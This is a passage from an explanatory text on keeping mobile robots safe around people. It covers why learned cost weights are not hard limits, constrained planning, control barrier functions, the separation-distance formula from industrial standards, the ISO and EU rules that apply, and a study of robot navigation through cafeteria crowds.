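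### Why a high weight is not a limit

With a weight of 0.90 on closeness and 1 on each metre of path, the robot in the corridor goes around a person if the detour is shorter than 2.7 m and otherwise passes close to them. Multiplying the closeness weight by ten only raises this threshold to 27 m. If crates block the wide path, the robot can only wait or squeeze past. With a weight of 1 on each second of waiting, it will squeeze past, even with the larger closeness weight, if the expected wait is longer than about 27 seconds.

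The weights that Kim and Pineau learned can send their wheelchair into a crowd in the same way. Suppose two routes, each two cells long, lead to the same place. The first goes through a crowded cell that more people are about to enter, then through a nearly empty one that people are leaving. Both cells on the second route have medium density and medium risk. If distance to the goal is the same on both routes, the remaining costs are:

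first route: (1.0 + 1.7) + (−1.2 − 2.3) = −0.8

second route: 2 × (−0.5 + 1.2) = 1.4

The planner takes the first route, because the cheap second cell more than makes up for the crowded first one.

A feature that becomes infinite at contact doesn't solve the problem either, because a gap of 5 cm still has a finite cost. The planner may even miss a collision if it calculates the cost only every half second. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the robot and the person move 1 m relative to each other between calculations.

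### Limits inside the planner

In constrained planning, the program minimises the learned cost but considers only trajectories that respect the limit:

minimise θ·f(ξ), subject to d(t) ≥ d_min at every time t

Here d(t) is the distance to the nearest person and d_min is the enforced minimum. The learned weights still determine which permitted trajectory the robot takes.

In the earlier clearance example, an enforced minimum distance of 1 m has no effect when the robot has 4 seconds of warning, because the robot already passes at 1.28 m between centres. With 2 seconds of warning, the limit has the same effect as multiplying the closeness weight by 3.8, and with 1 second, by 31. Permanently multiplying the weight by 31 would also keep the distance at 1 m with 1 second of warning, but with 4 seconds it would send the robot 4 m to the side.

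Sometimes no permitted trajectory exists. For example, moving 1 m sideways in 1 second would require a sideways acceleration of up to 6 m/s², which could tip the robot's load. In such cases the robot has to slow down or stop, so the planner must always keep a safe way to stop available.

The limit also applies only to predicted positions, so a planner like Kretzschmar's, which predicts that people will step aside, could still leave too little room if they don't.

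### A separate program that stops the robot

Kim and Pineau therefore add a separate safety check. One program plans a route to the goal on a map, and a second uses the learned costs to plan a local path through the people ahead. The safety check is a third program that runs in parallel with both. Several times a second, it uses simple hand-written rules to check for obstacles in front of the wheelchair, and it can stop the wheelchair if one is closer than about 1 m. Kim and Pineau included it to handle obstacles that appear suddenly and failures of the planner.

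The third program is useful because the wheelchair uses the learned costs only when a cell within about 4 m is crowded, and otherwise follows the shortest path. It also replans only after coming within about 0.25 m of its current waypoint, so someone may step in front of it between plans.

A stop rule protects only the people the wheelchair detects. Its depth camera has a 57° field of view, about 1.1 m wide at a distance of 1 m, so someone who approaches from the side can come much closer than 1 m without appearing in the image. In the hallway trial, the learned planner's closest distance averaged 1.06 m, so the distance probably fell below 1 m in some runs despite the rule.

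### Control barrier functions

A stop rule leaves the planner's commands alone until the robot reaches the limit, then overrides them completely. A *control barrier function* restricts the commands gradually as the robot gets closer. Let h be the distance the robot has to spare:

h = d − d_min

The barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

The left side is the rate at which the spare distance changes, and k is a positive number the engineer chooses. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If h starts above zero and the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)·exp(−kt), so it never reaches zero.

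The program compares the planner's command u_plan with the condition and makes the smallest change that satisfies it:

minimise |u − u_plan|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −k·h

Suppose d_min is 0.5 m, k is 1 per second, and a person is standing straight ahead. The robot may drive at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m away, 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away and 0.1 m/s when it is 0.6 m away. If the planner asks for 0.4 m/s at a distance of 1 m, the command goes through unchanged.

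A robot that drives at exactly the permitted speed must decelerate at k times that speed. With k = 1, a robot moving at 1 m/s must decelerate at 1 m/s². A robot with weaker brakes needs a smaller k, so that it starts slowing down earlier. If k is too large for the brakes, the robot can't carry out the commands and the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee also fails if the person keeps approaching. When someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition requires the robot to stop when they are 2.1 m apart and then back away, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it. A more realistic requirement is that the robot stops before anyone reaches it.

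The condition restricts only the part of the robot's velocity that points towards the person. When the robot passes someone in a straight line, the distance between them is no longer shrinking at the closest point, so the condition allows any speed there. An engineer who wants slow passes has to enforce a speed limit as well.

The smallest change to a command may also leave the robot stuck. When the robot drives straight at a standing person, the smallest change is to slow down without turning, so it stops in front of them. A planner that accounts for the limit and looks several seconds ahead could steer the robot around the person.

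### Learning the limit from demonstrations

Choosing d_min by hand brings back the task that inverse reinforcement learning was meant to replace. Some methods therefore infer the limit from recordings too. One way is to extend the maximum-entropy model:

P(ξ) = exp(−θ·f(ξ)) / Z_allowed for permitted trajectories, and 0 for forbidden ones

Z_allowed is the sum of exp(−cost) over only the permitted trajectories. If the program forbids trajectories that nobody took, the sum gets smaller and the recordings become more probable.

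Suppose the learned weights predict that 10% of passes will come within 0.4 m of a person, but none of 60 recorded passes does. Under those weights, the probability of this is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Forbidding such passes makes the recordings about 560 times more probable. This doesn't establish that there is a limit, because a higher weight on closeness could also explain why nobody came so close. A higher weight would still permit a close pass when the detour is long enough.

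The recordings don't determine where the limit is either. If the closest recorded pass was at 0.58 m, a limit of 0.58 m makes the recordings most probable, even though the driver might have been willing to go to 0.5 m. One careless pass at 0.2 m would lower the limit to 0.2 m, unless the program allows for mistakes.

The limit also depends on the features. In the hall where a person always stands at the wall, a program with only a wall feature would learn to keep a minimum distance from walls. Nothing would then stop the robot from driving into someone in the middle of the hall.

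Even with a feature for distance to people, the inferred limit can be wrong. Suppose a driver passes people at 0.6 m when driving at 0.5 m/s, and at 1.2 m when driving at 1.5 m/s. If the feature is distance, the inferred limit is 0.6 m at every speed, so the robot may pass at 0.6 m while driving at 1.5 m/s, although the driver kept 1.2 m at that speed. If the feature is distance divided by speed, the driver's values are 1.2 and 0.8 seconds, and the limit is 0.8 seconds. The robot may then pass at 0.4 m while driving at 0.5 m/s, although the driver kept 0.6 m at that speed.

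Leaving a relevant feature out of a safety limit does more damage than the word "limit" suggests, because engineers may treat the limit as a guarantee. It is safer to calculate the minimum distance to people using their walking speed and how quickly the robot can stop.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

Industrial robot safety has a formula for this, the *protective separation distance*. The robot has to start stopping before a person comes closer than this. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as

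S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or another body part that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If nobody measures the person's speed, the formula assumes 1.6 m/s. With a reaction time T_r and a braking time T_s,

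S_h = 1.6 × (T_r + T_s)

For a robot that drives at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes for 0.5 seconds over 0.25 m, this gives:

person: 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m

robot before braking: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

robot while braking: 0.25 m

The total is 1.31 m before adding C, Z_d and Z_r, and nearly three quarters of that is the person's movement. DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, also assumes that a person moves at 1.6 m/s for three-dimensional detection zones. According to Drives and Controls, ISO 13855:2024, a related standard for placing safety sensors, uses 2 m/s in some cases, which would raise the total to 1.55 m.

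The distance shrinks quickly when the robot slows down. The table assumes the same reaction time and the same braking strength.

| Robot's speed | Person walks | Robot travels | Separation before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.35 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.11 m | 0.67 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.35 m | 1.31 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.76 m | 1.20 m | 2.96 m |

If someone were walking straight at this robot, a rule that stops it when the person is 1 m away would be enough only at robot speeds up to about 0.77 m/s. At 1 m/s, the robot would stop too late.

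The driver in Kim and Pineau's hallway kept about 1 m from people, measured between centres, which leaves a gap of only about 0.4 m between the robot and the person's body in a side-by-side pass. The formula applies to that gap, so 0.4 m is the distance to compare with 1.31 m. To pass that closely under the formula, the robot in the example would have to slow down to about 0.2 m/s.

The formula gives a much larger distance because it assumes that the person walks straight at the robot and never reacts. In a hallway, most people walk past and adjust their paths. A driver can rely on people to do this, and the learned weights will reflect that reliance, but a distance meant to hold in every encounter can't depend on the person paying attention.

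Walls don't move, so S_h is zero for them and the same robot needs to keep only 0.35 m away at 1 m/s. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a similar distinction for factories, where a robot arm would keep a smaller distance from a driverless vehicle than from a worker, because hitting the vehicle costs only money. They tested thermal cameras to tell the two apart and detected a worker up to 4 m away, although clothing weakens the heat signal. If a mobile robot's detector misclassified a person as a pillar, the enforced distance would be 0.96 m too short. An engineer can avoid this by having the robot treat anything unidentified as a person.

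### Which rules cover which robots

The separation formula comes from rules for factories, but most of the robots discussed so far drive elsewhere. Several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a European Union law cover different parts of the field.

| Rule | Status | Robots covered |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | New edition published in 2025 | Industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public |
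| ISO 3691-4 | Second edition dates from 2023 | Driverless industrial trucks |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a revision in its final stage | Service robots for personal and commercial use |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Machinery placed on the EU market, including autonomous mobile machines |

The second part of ISO 10218, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), makes its annex on separation distance mandatory for anyone who follows the standard. It also includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on people and robots working together. It excludes service robots in places open to the public and robots that carry people. It also doesn't cover the driving hazards of a mobile platform with a robot arm mounted on it.

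A delivery robot in a shopping centre or a hospital corridor therefore falls outside ISO 10218, but engineers can still use the formula. ISO's earlier *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) notes that its safety principles can be useful in other areas of robotics.

ISO 13482 is the standard that best fits such a robot. In June 2026 its revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The revision considers the conditions under which a robot and a person touch, and excludes industrial and medical uses. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people, so it does not cover a robotic wheelchair with a passenger. ISO 3691-4, rather than ISO 13482, covers a cart that moves pallets around a warehouse.

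ISO is also working on requirements common to both groups in *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 25874), which was still a working draft in April 2026.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, whereas the Machinery Regulation is binding. Manufacturers who place a machine on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must follow the Machinery Directive of 2006, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. The new regulation is meant to address risks from autonomous mobile machines and AI.

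In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the EU's machinery rules and AI Act work together. According to Eurogip, a French organisation that follows European workplace-safety rules, the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. A manufacturer whose stop system uses a neural network to detect people will therefore mainly have to follow the Machinery Regulation.

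### Robots that stop in crowds

A common objection to fixed distances is that they immobilise a robot where people stand close together. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested five ways of controlling a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a drinks fountain. Over about three months, they attempted around 800 runs and completed 488.

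The reactive planner drove the robot only straight ahead, at up to 0.3 m/s. Ten times a second, it predicted where people would be half a second later, rejected speeds with too high a risk of collision and chose the fastest remaining speed. It was always safe, but above a density of 0.55 people per square metre it stopped making progress and waited for the crowd to thin out.

The separation formula would have been even more restrictive. The robot needed half a second to stop from full speed. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives 1.07 m, of which 0.96 m is the person's walking. In a crowd spread randomly at 0.55 people per square metre, an average of two people are within that distance of the robot's centre, and nobody is for only about 14% of the time. (The researchers rescaled their densities so that 1 was a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, so the true number of people may have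 been higher.)

The noncooperative planner could steer, but it predicted people's movements without accounting for their reactions to the robot. It often made the robot creep along the walls to avoid the crowd, which required more precise movement than the robot could manage. Two cooperative planners predicted how the robot and the people would make room for each other. One assumed a single known destination for each person, and the other considered several. An operator stayed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted the runs the operator stopped as unsafe.

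| Control method | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | None | – |
| Human operators | 85 | None | – |

After adjusting for crowd density, the best cooperative planner was about twice as safe as the noncooperative one, which is a large difference. The last column makes this adjustment by applying each planner's failure rate at each density to the mix of crowds that the noncooperative planner faced. The raw figures suggest that the best planner was more than three times as safe, but the noncooperative planner happened to face denser crowds. The failure rates at high density come from only a few runs.

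The best cooperative planner was also nearly as fast as the human operators at most densities. This result supports the objection that a robot has to rely on people's cooperation to get through a crowd. However, the reactive planner couldn't steer, so its failure doesn't show that every planner with a fixed limit would get stuck. The operator's presence probably also influenced the crowd, as Trautman and colleagues acknowledge.

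The study also does not show that a robot can do without an enforced limit. The best planner needed an emergency stop in about one in five runs, each only 6 m long, and every autonomous planner that the researchers could test in crowds above 0.8 people per square metre failed consistently. The cooperative planners discouraged closeness only by making close trajectories less probable, which is another finite penalty. The operator enforced the actual limit, and could let people come within 1 m as long as they were moving out of the way.

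An automatic system could relax the limit by slowing the robot down. At 0.2 m/s, the robot with the stronger brakes needs 0.35 m instead of 1.31 m. In a tighter crowd, the robot may have to accept gentle contact. Industrial safety rules allow this under *power and force limiting*, which keeps the robot's force low enough that a touch doesn't injure anyone. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe earlier work that combined this with separation monitoring, so that a robot arm kept moving near a worker and stopped completely only on contact. For a mobile robot, low speed matters most, because an 80 kg robot has 40 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s but only 1.6 joules at 0.2 m/s.

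Trautman and colleagues note that people find a completely stopped robot hard to understand, since it might be switched off or waiting for them. When a collision was imminent, their cooperative planners set the forward speed to zero but kept the robot turning to look for a way through. A stop system that cuts only the forward motion would let the robot show people that it is still active by turning, if it is round enough not to hit anyone as it does so.
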